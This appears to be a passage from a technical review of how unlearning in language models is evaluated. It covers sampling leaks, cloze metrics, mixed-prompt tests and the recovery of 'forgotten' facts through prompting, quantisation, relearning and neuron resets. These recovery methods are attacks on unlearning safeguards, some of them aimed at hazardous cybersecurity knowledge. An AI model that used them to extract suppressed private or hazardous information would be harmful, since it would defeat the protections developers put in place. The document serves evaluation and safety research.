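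If they sample instead, the chance that the correct answer appears at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

where $p$ is its probability on each attempt. With $p = 0.2$, that is 0.67 after five samples, 0.89 after ten and 0.99 after 20.

Small probabilities add up in the same way across a forget set. If each of 50 correct answers has a probability of 1%, greedy decoding produces none of them, but with 100 samples per item, about 32 will appear at least once. A fair comparison requires the same number of samples from a retain-only model. If that model gives "Oslo, Norway" a probability of 5%, perhaps because the name sounds Scandinavian, it also has a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 20 attempts.

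Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2025) made an early case for judging unlearning on sampled answers. *Leak@$k$* (2025) notes that most evaluations still use greedy decoding because it is easy to reproduce, and criticizes the earlier sampling work for averaging leakage across answers. In the Forsberg example, the average match rate is about 20% whether researchers draw five answers or 500, so it doesn't show what a persistent user could find. *Leak@$k$* instead measures how leakage builds up over $k$ attempts, and concludes that unlearned models still leak the forgotten information when their answers are sampled.

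It also shows why one unlikely token can matter so much. When the model happened to produce "1", the first token of a sensitive answer, it became much more confident about the tokens that followed, "3" and "years". As in the DPO example, most of the suppression was at the start of the answer.

One proposed remedy trains the model to give less varied answers, so that its samples resemble its greedy answer. This reduces leaks, but *Leak@$k$* argues that good unlearning should keep the variety and remove only the sensitive tokens. Making the answers less varied also doesn't remove anything from the weights.

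In Qian and colleagues' tests, sampling recovered the answers to 42.4% of the direct questions that Llama-3.1-8B had apparently forgotten after gradient ascent, and 49.2% after NPO. For multi-step questions, the rates were higher, at 56.3% after gradient ascent and 59.1% after NPO. However, Ding and colleagues' sampling attack on CUSE made little difference.

A sampled leak also matters more if the person asking can recognise the right answer. Someone who draws 20 answers about Forsberg will typically see Stockholm seven times and Oslo four times, so Stockholm looks more likely to be right. With a password, how often each answer appears doesn't matter, because a thief can try them all.

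### Deliberate attempts to recover the facts

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested whether strategic prompting can bring back facts that a standard benchmark counts as forgotten. They used four methods to make Llama-3.2-3B forget two TOFU authors, covered by 40 questions in total.

| Model | Benchmark forget quality (0 to 1) | Recovery by prompting |
|---|---|---|
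| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO (rewards plausible alternative answers) | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The first three methods scored almost perfectly on the benchmark's measure of forgetting, but prompting recovered the facts from the resulting models nearly as well as from the model that had not undergone unlearning.

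Both columns need caution. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model and a retain-only model, which is not the same as Qian and colleagues' measure. A high value means the test found no clear difference, which is weak evidence of similarity with only 40 questions.

The recovery rate counts any response that a judge model scored above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how much of the reference answer it revealed. This threshold is low, because the judge's scores closely followed ROUGE-L, with a correlation of 0.92, and the retain-only model in Wang and colleagues' tests averaged about 0.4 on ROUGE for TOFU questions about authors it didn't know. A person who checked ten responses disagreed with the judge on three. Two were plausible wrong answers that had counted as leaks, and one was a real leak that scored 0.19.

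A model that had never seen the two authors might therefore also have a substantial "recovery" rate. NPO would have achieved 22% of the possible fall from 87.5% if that rate were 20%, and 53% if it were 60%. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain with so few facts. Even so, the study is good evidence that a high benchmark score and resistance to prompting are separate things, since SimNPO scored 0.999 but had a recovery rate only 13 points below the original model's.

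Plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced far fewer leaks (2.95%). But Gupta and colleagues counted these leaks by word overlap and found none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. If the reference answers were in English, answers in those scripts would have matched almost nothing, even if the model knew the fact.

### Recovery by changing the weights

Unlike prompting, two other tests change the model's weights, but in ways that shouldn't supply the missing facts. If the model then produces those facts, they must have been there already, apart from lucky guesses.

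The first is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory by rounding it to the nearest point on a coarse grid. Suppose the grid points are 0.1 apart and unlearning changed a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so quantisation cancels the change. This is common because unlearning methods keep their changes small to protect the rest of the model. If each change is a tenth of the distance between grid points, and the weights are spread evenly between them, nine out of ten weights round to the value they would have had without unlearning.

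Qian and colleagues compared how many apparently forgotten answers came back after quantisation with how many came back under sampling. The table shows the percentages for direct questions.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, sampling | Llama-3.1-8B, quantised | Qwen3-14B, sampling | Qwen3-14B, quantised | Qwen3-32B, sampling | Qwen3-32B, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4 | 85.7 | 18.0 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 77.7 |
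| NPO | 49.2 | 82.3 | 29.8 | 82.1 | 39.0 | 86.9 |
| Task vector | 32.6 | 39.0 | 15.9 | 66.4 | 32.5 | 56.8 |
| RMU | 73.5 | 59.2 | 32.1 | 27.6 | 33.7 | 17.9 |
| Attention shifting | 78.1 | 55.9 | 96.0 | 79.0 | 90.8 | 0.0 |

For gradient ascent and NPO, quantisation restored more than three-quarters of the answers on all three models. This can happen unintentionally, because people routinely quantise models to run them on cheaper hardware. One test isn't enough, as the last row shows. On Qwen3-32B, quantisation recovered nothing after attention shifting, but sampling recovered 90.8%.

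The second test, relearning, briefly trains the unlearned model and checks whether the old facts return. Training on the tested facts would teach them again, so Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) split the forgotten facts into two groups, fine-tuned the model on one, and tested it on the other. They chose facts for the second group that nobody could work out from the first. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

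The same design would suit a cloze test. With 25 people in the forget set, researchers could retrain the unlearned model on 12 of the profiles and test it on the blanks about the other 13. They would give a retain-only model the same extra training, since practice with the format and a better idea of typical answers would help both models. Any rise in the unlearned model's score beyond the retain-only model's rise would come from facts it still had.

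Researchers can also look for the mechanism that suppresses the answers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 新智元, some of the models did little better than chance when they had to choose a letter from A to D. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the answers themselves. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before.

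That result alone isn't decisive, because wrong options can be easy to spot, as they were in the TOFU quiz. The interventions are stronger evidence. For two of the methods, removing a single direction of change from the model's internal signals raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In some other models, resetting a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers. One direction or a few dozen neurons could hardly contain that many facts, so most of the information must have stayed elsewhere in the network.

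### When is suppression enough?

A method removes a fact if the weights no longer hold information about it, and suppresses the fact if the information is still there but the model doesn't normally give it. A single cloze score isn't enough to determine which happened. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds that the field has no standard evaluation that reliably distinguishes removal from suppression.

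Researchers can get closer by running each recovery test on both the unlearned model and a retain-only model:

$$\text{excess recovery} = R_T(\text{unlearned}) - R_T(\text{retain-only})$$

$R_T$ is the share of forget-set facts that a model produces under test $T$, such as rewording the prompt, drawing 20 samples, quantising the model or relearning. Suppose the unlearned model fills 10% of the blanks and the retain-only model fills 8%, but after relearning they fill 60% and 12%. The unlearned model's excess over the retain-only model rises from 2 points to 48, which is clear evidence of suppression. If the excess stays near zero on every test, removal becomes more plausible, although an untried test might still recover the facts.

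Developers don't always need to remove knowledge from a model. The article in 新智元 notes that blocking dangerous answers has some value even if the hazardous knowledge remains. The case for suppression is stronger where nobody is trying to get around the block. When developers train a coding model to stop suggesting a deprecated function, for example, it does no harm if the old name can still be recovered from the weights. Suppression can also be enough for a hosted chat assistant that should stop volunteering a private person's address to ordinary users, because the company controls the weights and sampling settings and can also filter the output. To check suppression, researchers should use the questions that users really ask and draw several answers to each, with the same settings as the live service.

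Suppression works poorly for secrets such as passwords, where one successful extraction in a thousand attempts is enough to do harm, and for hazardous knowledge that a determined person will try to extract. It also offers little protection once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can quantise the model, retrain it or sample from it without limit. Whether suppression fulfils a promise to erase someone's data depends on what the promise means. If it only means that the service won't repeat the data, good suppression may be enough, but if it means that the model no longer contains the data, a failed blank is very little evidence that the developer has kept it.

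## Does the score show that instruction-following and use of context survived?

The score shows little about whether instruction-following and use of context survived. A high cloze score is evidence that a model can still fill in a blank as asked, because an answer in the wrong form can't match. But a low score doesn't show that the model has lost this ability, since a model that has only forgotten the facts also scores low. The score shows even less about use of context, because most cloze items supply hardly any. More direct tests show that unlearning can leave a model unable to use supplied text or to answer two questions in one prompt, even when it does well on forget and retain questions asked separately.

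### The comparison behind the claim

The claim in MLLMU-Bench comes from using gradient ascent to make LLaVA unlearn 25 people, first with photographs and text together and then with text alone. On multiple-choice questions, each version removed knowledge better when the questions came in the form it had trained on. On free-form and fill-in-the-blank questions, the text-only version lowered forget-set scores more, whether or not the question included a photograph.

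They explain this by arguing that choosing an option demands little of a model, while writing an answer requires it to stick to the instruction and the context. They suggest that text-only unlearning disrupts the ability to do so. Since a blank counts as correct only if the answer matches exactly, they conclude that the cloze score partly measures this ability.

An exact match does require instruction-following, because a model that rambles, refuses or ignores the blank can't produce only "Oslo, Norway". The comparison with multiple-choice scores is less convincing, because recalling a fact is also harder than recognising it among four options. If text-only gradient ascent weakened the model's memory of these people, the model might still pick the right option but fail to recall the answer unaided. The scores would then show the same pattern even if the model could still follow instructions.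 Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found the cause of the gap.

They also interpret the larger fall both as a success for text-only unlearning, which they describe as excelling at cloze tasks, and as a sign that the method disrupts instruction-following. Both effects may be present, but if the model lost a match only because it rambled, it didn't forget the fact.

### What the score leaves open

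Every exact match is an answer in valid form, so the share of answers in valid form is at least as high as the score. On the retain set, LLaVA scored 27.83% before gradient ascent and 18.96% afterwards. The share in valid form could have been anywhere from the score up to 100% both times, so it could even have risen.

Liu and colleagues print answers to four cloze items from each of the four methods that change the model's weights. Ten of these 16 answers are wrong, but only three of the ten have the wrong form, being full sentences such as "She was born in USA". The other seven are short phrases, such as "fish" where the answer is "turtle", or a woman's birthplace where the answer is her current home. Liu and colleagues labelled one answer, "Jack", as not answering the question, although the blank asked for a parrot's name. They write that unlearned models usually fail to follow the instruction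 and fill in the blank correctly, which combines failing to follow the instruction with giving a wrong answer. Four chosen examples can't show which failure is more common, but a count over all the answers could.

In the same study, LLaVA had a system prompt instructing it to give no personal information. A model that followed this instruction would have scored close to zero on both sets, but LLaVA scored almost as high as it did without the prompt. The high score here means that the model did not follow the instruction.

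To use the context in an item such as "Lena Forsberg lives in [Blank]", the model needs to understand little more than a name and a relation. Items with a photograph require more, but a model may fail those only because it no longer recognises the face.

Even when an item contains useful context, exact match gives no credit for using it. One printed item reads "This person owns a pet [Blank] named Shelly", and the right answer is "turtle". After unlearning with three of the methods, Idefics2 answered "dogggggg", "fish" and "This person owns a pet parrot named Shelly." All three answers score 0, but each names a pet, so the models had evidently used the sentence to work out what kind of word was missing.

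### Controls that would separate the causes

Researchers could find out why a cloze score fell by adding four checks, most of which need only a few hundred extra prompts.

- Put the answer in the prompt. An item could read "Lena Forsberg was born in Stockholm, Sweden, and lives in Oslo, Norway. Lena Forsberg lives in [Blank]." The model doesn't need to remember anything, but it has to choose the right one of two places. Some items should use newly invented people, so that no memory can help or interfere.
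- Ask about common knowledge, as in "The capital of France is [Blank]". The original model should answer these items correctly before unlearning, so a later failure is unlikely to come from the forget set.
- Count the answers in valid form, right or wrong. "Stockholm, Sweden" is a valid way to fill the blank about Forsberg's home, while "She was born in USA" isn't.
- Run a separate test of instruction-following, such as IFEval. Its prompts contain instructions that a program can check, for example to write at least a certain number of words or to avoid commas.

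The format-compliance rate is the number of answers in valid form divided by the number of items. It is best measured on the first two kinds of control item. On a blank about a forgotten person, "I don't know" is a sensible reply from a model that doesn't know, so it should not count as a failure to follow instructions. The control items avoid this problem because they don't depend on the forgotten facts. The rate on them is also a reasonable estimate of $f$ in the earlier formula, the share of recalled facts that the model gives in the requested form.

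The table shows what each cause predicts, compared with the original model.

| What unlearning did | Retain-set blanks | Answer in prompt | Common knowledge | Valid form | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed facts about retained people | fall | same | same | same | same |
| Made the model write sentences instead of phrases | fall | fall | fall | falls | may fall |
| Weakened its use of supplied text | about the same | fall | same | same | may fall |
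| Damaged the whole model | fall | fall | fall | falls | falls |

The ordinary retain-set score falls in three of the four rows, so that score alone is not enough to tell the three causes apart. In the remaining row, the model has become worse at using context, but the score hardly changes.

Real results will often be mixed. For example, a model that has learned to refuse questions about people would fail the items about Forsberg even with the answer in the prompt, but would still name the capital of France. Comparing its responses to questions about forget-set names, retain-set names, and new names would show how far the refusals had spread.

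Running the same checks on a retain-only model would show which changes to expect from successful unlearning. Yoon and colleagues argue that unlearning shouldn't suppress a capability that this reference model has. A retain-only model should be no worse than the original at copying a city from the prompt, so if the unlearned model does substantially worse on that control, unlearning has damaged it.

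### When the answer is in the prompt

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, ran a version of the first control. They used six methods to make Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B forget 5% of the authors in TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. They then asked about those authors again, this time with the correct answer in the prompt and an instruction to use it. This matters because someone may ask a company to remove personal records from a model and later paste the same records into a chat for help with them.

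A language model judged the answers. On Gemma, all six methods lowered performance, by 15.5% to 100%. On Qwen3, every method except UNDIAL lowered it, by 13.4% to 100%. UNDIAL trains the model towards altered answers instead of penalising the original ones, and it was less effective than some of the other methods at stopping the model from giving the answers unaided.

One prompt contained the answer to its question, which was how a Kuwaiti author brought Kuwait into French-language books. After RMU, Gemma repeated the syllable "den". After gradient ascent it repeated the letter "n", and after training to prefer refusals it wrote only "patrie". The model treated with NPO wrote something closer to a sentence, with invented details and the non-word "Gulf-Fieber".

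In several of these failures, the model could no longer write coherently once the prompt mentioned a forgotten author, which is a broader problem than failing to find an answer in a text. The damage did not necessarily extend to every subject. When Peng and colleagues asked ordinary questions without the extra text, RMU had the best overall balance of forgetting and retained performance, but it scored below 0.05 out of 1 when the prompt supplied the answer. Their test used only forgotten authors, so it doesn't measure how well the models could answer from a text about someone else. Peng and colleagues also trained for up to 20 epochs (passes through the data) instead of TOFU's usual five, which may have made the damage worse.

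They then tried to prevent it by adding a third term to the training objective:

$$-\lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \lambda_c C$$

$L_f$ and $L_r$ are the losses on the forget and retain sets, and the $\lambda$ values weight the terms. $C$ penalises the model for answering differently from the original model when the prompt supplies the forgotten fact. Adding this penalty raised the average score across three methods when the answer was supplied, from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3. With RMU, the score rose to 0.99 on Gemma and 0.97 on Qwen3.

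Without the answer in the prompt, the judge's scores for the forgotten authors changed by only two or three points on average, and performance on other data changed by less than 1%. Two models can therefore score almost the same on separate forget and retain questions even though only one can use supplied text about the forgotten people. Peng and colleagues used full questions, but fill-in-the-blank questions without the answer in the prompt would have the same weakness.

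### Damage on general tests

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports scores on two general tests, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, alongside accuracy on the forget and retain sets. CommonsenseQA is multiple-choice with five options, so guessing gives about 20%. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems that state all the numbers, but the model has to work through several steps and write the answer.

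| Model | Forget set | Retain set | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9 | 65.5 | 73.1 | 39.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 37.8 | 37.9 | 62.2 | 1.0 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 64.3 | 55.9 | 64.9 | 1.4 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model's performance in every column. The last row is more worrying for anyone who relies on a retain-set score, because that model kept 85% of its retain-set accuracy and 89% of its CommonsenseQA score but lost 96% of its score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. The cause of that loss is unclear, since GSM8K tests reasoning as well as use of the question's text, and a model that garbles its final number also fails. Still, the result shows that a model can lose almost all of another skill while its accuracy on retained facts falls only modestly.

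For MLLMU-Bench, the best evidence of wider damage also comes from tests other than the fill-in-the-blank test. Liu and colleagues ran MMMU, which tests reasoning about images and text, and LLaVA-Bench, which measures how helpful a model's responses are. Scores on both tended to fall as forgetting increased. This makes it more plausible that some of their unlearned models had become worse at following instructions, but the fill-in-the-blank scores add little evidence of that.

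Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended MLLMU-Bench to models that write out their reasoning. A second model judges, by majority vote over three runs, whether the reasoning about people outside the forget set is valid and supported by the evidence in the prompt. This comes much closer to measuring use of context than exact match does, because it evaluates how the model reached its answer. They found that unlearning methods designed for text-only reasoning models severely damaged reasoning in this setting. With methods designed for image models, facts that the model was supposed to forget appeared more often in its reasoning.

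### Forget and retain questions in one prompt

Most studies test forgotten and retained facts in separate prompts. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language-model unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% evaluated models with a forget set and a retain set. They argue that this rewards methods that only teach a model to tell the two kinds of question apart.

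One test put two TOFU questions in the same prompt, one about the forgotten author Nikolai Abilov and one about the retained author Adwoa Ampomah. A model retrained without the forget set behaved as it should, inventing an answer about Abilov and naming Ampomah correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals refused to answer either question. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions, did not flag the prompt, and the model answered both. The refusal-trained model and ECO both had good retain-set scores when retain questions were asked alone.

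Thaker and colleagues also changed a multiple-choice exam, replacing one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the data to forget. The accuracy of a model treated with RMU fell by 28%, to near the level of guessing, while the original model generally did slightly better than before. The answer format hadn't changed, so it can't explain the fall; the term disrupted the model's answers even to questions on unrelated subjects.

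Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned these ideas into BLUR, a benchmark built on four existing ones. When they repeated the multiple-choice test with a wider range of terms, RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, but gradient ascent and NPO were hardly affected. Pairing a retain question with a forget question hurt more of the methods. They used ROUGE-L recall to measure how much of the original model's answer to the retain question reappeared in the unlearned model's response. For gradient ascent on RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, recall fell from 0.249 with the retain question alone to 0.092 with the pair. On Harry Potter, it fell from 0.311 to 0.142.

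Unlearning probably didn't cause all of that fall. Hu and colleagues compared both responses with the original model's answer to the retain question alone, but they don't report the original model's own score on the combined prompts. In their printed example, the original model states Euler's theorem one way when asked about it alone and starts quite differently when another question comes first, so it would have lost overlap too.

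Perplexity helps distinguish fluent answers with the wrong content from broken text. It is low when the original model assigns a text high probability and high when it doesn't. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the perplexity of the combined answers was 1.9, against 1.5 for the original model's answers. After gradient ascent on hazardous knowledge, it was 574, against 2.1. The Harry Potter model was still writing ordinary prose, but the hazardous-knowledge model had largely stopped producing sensible text.

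Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, put a number on how well a model separates the two kinds of question. They give it mixed pairs in both orders and average its scores on the retain questions (RIS) and on the forget questions (FIS):

$$\text{SEPS} = \max(\text{RIS} - \text{FIS},\ 0)$$

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or answers everything. The table shows some of the results for Llama-2-7B after it was supposed to forget two TOFU authors. The first two columns of numbers are for questions asked one at a time, and higher is better in every column.

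| Method | Retained performance | Forgetting | SEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Maximum entropy with retain-set training | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Refusal preference with retain-set training | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| "I don't know" with answer preservation | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

Maximum entropy, which makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible, has excellent scores in the first two columns but fails almost completely on mixed pairs. With methods like this one, pairing a retain question with a forget question lowered the retain question's score to the level of a forget question. Models trained to refuse were more likely to answer the first of two forget questions than the second of two retain questions, apparently because they had learned to handle only one question at a time.

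SEPS wouldn't reach 1 even with ideal unlearning, because it partly measures word overlap and similarity of meaning, and a plausible wrong answer gets some credit for both. A retain-only model's score would be a fairer target than 1. Still, 0.04 is very low for a model that appears to remember and forget the right things when asked about them separately.

Thaker and colleagues found that gradient ascent was stable on paired questions, although its scores were lower to begin with. But Jeung and colleagues found a SEPS of only 0.02 for gradient ascent with retain-set training. The two groups used different measures, and Thaker and colleagues trained for one epoch while Jeung and colleagues trained for up to ten. Results for one version of a method may therefore not carry over to another.

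Jeung and colleagues improved the results by including mixed prompts in the unlearning, and the improvement held with up to eight questions in a prompt. A cloze benchmark could test for the same problem by putting a blank about Lena Forsberg next to one about a retained person. If the model fills the retained person's blank correctly only when that blank appears alone, unlearning has affected more than the model's memory of Forsberg.

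### Grading correctness and quality separately

A judge can also grade an answer's content separately from its quality as a response. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 grade unlearned models from 0 to 2 on how much forgotten content they revealed, how accurately they answered retain questions, and the quality of those answers.

BLADE is an unlearning method that trains a small set of added weights and limits how far the loss on the retain set may rise. Its developers removed or replaced one part at a time to see what each contributed. These are some of the grades on the Harry Potter part of MUSE.

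| Version | Content revealed | Retain accuracy | Retain quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.14 | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| Trains all the weights | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| No limit on retain-set loss | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Training all the weights halved the accuracy of the retain answers but lowered their quality by only 26%. The model had lost a lot of knowledge but still wrote fairly good responses. Without the limit on retain-set loss, accuracy and quality both fell by 83%, so the model had lost much more than facts. An exact-match score would have made all three altered versions look excellent on the forget set, and on the retain set it would have shown only that each had become worse.

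The grades come from a single training run for each version. The two retain grades are also probably not independent, because a judge may lower both when a response is wrong. A response can also be well written and still ignore the requested format. For cloze answers, a better second grade would be whether the answer is a short phrase of the kind that fits the blank. "Bergen, Norway" would then get no credit for accuracy and full credit for form.

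## How well does the metric separate models that learned the facts from models that never did?

On MLLMU-Bench, cloze accuracy is only a little better than chance at separating models that learned the facts from models that never did. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of models trained with and without the facts to be forgotten. Given one model of each kind, cloze accuracy identified the one that had learned the facts 62.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Several other metrics did much better on the same benchmark, so the training had left traces that cloze accuracy mostly failed to detect.

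### How to test a metric

Researchers can test a metric on two pools of models whose training history they control, one that has learned the target facts and one that hasn't. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) developed this procedure for text-only models in *OpenUnlearning*, and Chen and colleagues adapted it for models that take images.

The models within a pool also differ, so a metric can't score well just by detecting a training format. Some models with the facts learned them from the original questions and answers, some from reworded versions and some from biographies. Some models without the facts trained on the retain set alone. Others also trained on the forget-set questions paired with wrong answers, or on biographies of unrelated celebrities.

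The researchers score every model on the forget set and calculate the AUC, which they call faithfulness. It equals the share of pairs, one model from each pool, in which the model with the facts scores higher. A tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{n \in N}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_p > s_n] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{1}[s_p = s_n]\right)$$

Here $P$ is the pool of models that learned the facts, $N$ is the pool of models that never did, and $s$ is a model's score. Suppose three models in $P$ correctly fill 14%, 12% and 9% of the blanks, and three in $N$ correctly fill 13%, 12% and 8%. Pairing each model in $P$ with each model in $N$ gives nine pairs.

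| | Without: 13% | Without: 12% | Without: 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With: 14% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With: 12% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| With: 9% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 5.5, so the AUC is 5.5/9, or 0.61. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. If the scores had been 33%, 32% and 31% with the facts and 30%, 29% and 28% without them, the AUC would be 1, even though the lowest score with the facts would be only one point above the highest score without them.

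The second part of the procedure tests whether models that a metric classes as having forgotten the facts still appear to have forgotten them after further changes. The researchers choose the score threshold that best separates the two pools and use it to identify unlearned models that have apparently forgotten the facts. They discard models that have lost more than 20% of their general performance, then quantise the rest, or retrain them briefly on the forget set, and score them again. Models should still be classed as having forgotten the facts after quantisation. The retraining, unlike that in Deeb and Roger's relearning test, includes the tested facts, so the researchers check whether the unlearned model's score recovers faster than a retain-only model's.

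### The results for 13 metrics

Chen and colleagues, who include the developers of VGID, used LLaVA-1.5-7B and the version of MLLMU-Bench in which 10% of the people are to be forgotten. These are the results for all 13 metrics, in order of faithfulness.

| Metric | What it uses | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS test | Difference from a retain-only model's truth ratios | 0.991 | 0.900 | 0.727 |
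| JS distance | Difference from a retain-only model's probabilities | 0.934 | 0.697 | 0.681 |
| Answer probability | Probability of the correct answer | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.789 |
| BLEU | Short runs of words shared with the reference | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared word sequence | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.964 |
| ZLIB | Loss, adjusted for how well the answer compresses | 0.826 | 0.985 | 0.623 |
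| Min-K% | Probability of the answer's least likely tokens | 0.816 | 0.959 | 0.555 |
| Truth ratio | Probability of a correct answer against false ones | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| LOSS | Loss on the correct answer | 0.813 | 0.988 | 0.703 |
| GradNorm | Size of the loss gradient for the answer | 0.813 | 1.000 | 0.892 |
| **Cloze** | Blanks filled correctly | **0.626** | **0.995** | **0.978** |
| Multiple choice | Options chosen correctly | 0.604 | 0.978 | 0.930 |
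| Min-K%++ | Min-K%, standardised against the other possible tokens | 0.586 | 0.753 | 0.297 |

Cloze accuracy ranks 11th of 13 on faithfulness and third on combined robustness. Its combined robustness score is 0.986, the harmonic mean of the last two columns.

An AUC of 0.626 is too low to judge a single model reliably. If the scores in each pool followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would classify about 59% of the models correctly, compared with about 95% for an AUC of 0.991.

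The precision of these figures depends on the size of the pools, which Chen and colleagues don't state. They used three training sets and five learning rates per pool, which makes 15 training runs. But 15 models on each side would give 225 pairs, and no number of wins and ties out of 225 rounds to 0.870 or 0.910. They may have saved two versions of each model, as Dorna and colleagues did. That would make 30 models per pool and 900 pairs, which fits all 13 values. The standard error for cloze would then be about 0.07, so it is uncertain whether cloze does better than random guessing, but its gap to the best metrics is much too large to be sampling error.

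The appendix also has the scores of one original model and one retain-only model on the forget set with photographs.

| Measure | Original model | Retain-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze accuracy | 13.54% | 12.50% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 38.78% | 36.73% |
| ROUGE-L on free answers | 0.242 | 0.207 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.499 | 0.254 |

The published cloze scores on the forget set all fit a total of 96 items, so the original model filled 13 blanks correctly and the retain-only model filled 12. On the test set, which covers the same people with altered photographs and questions, the retain-only model filled 13 and the original model filled 11. However, the original model assigned almost twice as much probability to the correct answer as the retain-only model did.

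This comparison also provides a floor, the score of a model that never learned the facts, which the original MLLMU-Bench results lacked. The floor is 12.50% and the model scored 13.54% before unlearning, so complete forgetting should remove one match. Gradient difference lowered the score to 8.33%, which is five matches fewer than before unlearning and four below the floor. Gradient ascent lowered it to zero, but that model also scored zero on most tests of general ability.

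The KS test's score of 0.991 calls for some caution. The test measures how much a model's answers differ from those of a retain-only model, so the retain-only model's own distance should be close to zero. In the appendix, it is 0.150, slightly more than the original model's 0.140. Chen and colleagues may have used another reference model or another version of the metric for the faithfulness test, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

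### Does high robustness make up for low faithfulness?

A metric that barely responds to whether a model knows the facts will change little when that knowledge returns, so its scores can look stable because it is insensitive. Dorna and colleagues give the extreme case of a metric that always returns the same value, which would be robust but entirely unfaithful. Applying this argument to the 0.986 for cloze is an inference, and Chen and colleagues' published formulas support about half of it.

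They define robustness to quantisation as

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{u_{\text{after}}}{u_{\text{before}}},\ 1\right)$$

where $u$ is a score for successful unlearning. For cloze, $u$ is presumably 1 minus the accuracy, as it is elsewhere in their calculations. Suppose an unlearned model starts at the retain-only level, and quantisation brings back everything it had forgotten. Its cloze accuracy rises from 12.50% to 13.54%, and $Q$ is $0.8646/0.8750 = 0.988$. The metric would get a nearly perfect score for robustness even though its verdict had been completely wrong.

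The same relapse would give answer probability a $Q$ of only $0.501/0.746 = 0.67$, so the published values, 0.995 for cloze and 0.928 for probability, aren't directly comparable. If every model had started at the retain-only level, 0.995 would mean that cloze accuracy had recovered about 42% of the gap to the original model, and 0.928 that probability had recovered about 22%. The unlearned models started from various levels, so these percentages only illustrate how much the scale matters.

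Quantisation can also make a model write worse answers, which lowers its cloze accuracy whether or not it still has the facts. Because the formula caps the score at 1, it then gives the metric the maximum score. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) criticises earlier robustness formulas for this reason and replaces them with versions that penalise changes in either direction.

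The argument is weaker for relearning, where the formula is

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{retain-only}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}} + \epsilon},\ 1\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much each model's unlearning score falls during the extra training, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If cloze accuracy rises by 8 points in the retain-only model and 10 in the unlearned model, $R$ is 0.8. If it rises by 0.8 and 1 point, $R$ is still 0.8. A weak response in both models therefore doesn't raise $R$, and a metric that didn't change in either model would have an $R$ of 0.

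The 0.978 for cloze therefore means that the unlearned models' accuracy mostly rose no faster than the retain-only model's. The unlearned models may have forgotten the facts, or the test may be measuring something else, such as practice with the wording of the profiles, which would help both kinds of model about equally. The AUC of 0.626 makes the second explanation hard to rule out.

### Why is the AUC so low?

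The forget set is small, which adds noise. At 13% accuracy, the standard error on 96 independent items is about 3.4 points, more than three times the gap between the original and retain-only models. Even if the small number of items caused all the overlap between the pools, cloze would need about 17 times as many, or roughly 1,700 blanks, to match BLEU's AUC of 0.910. Adding items also wouldn't average out the differences between models trained at different learning rates.

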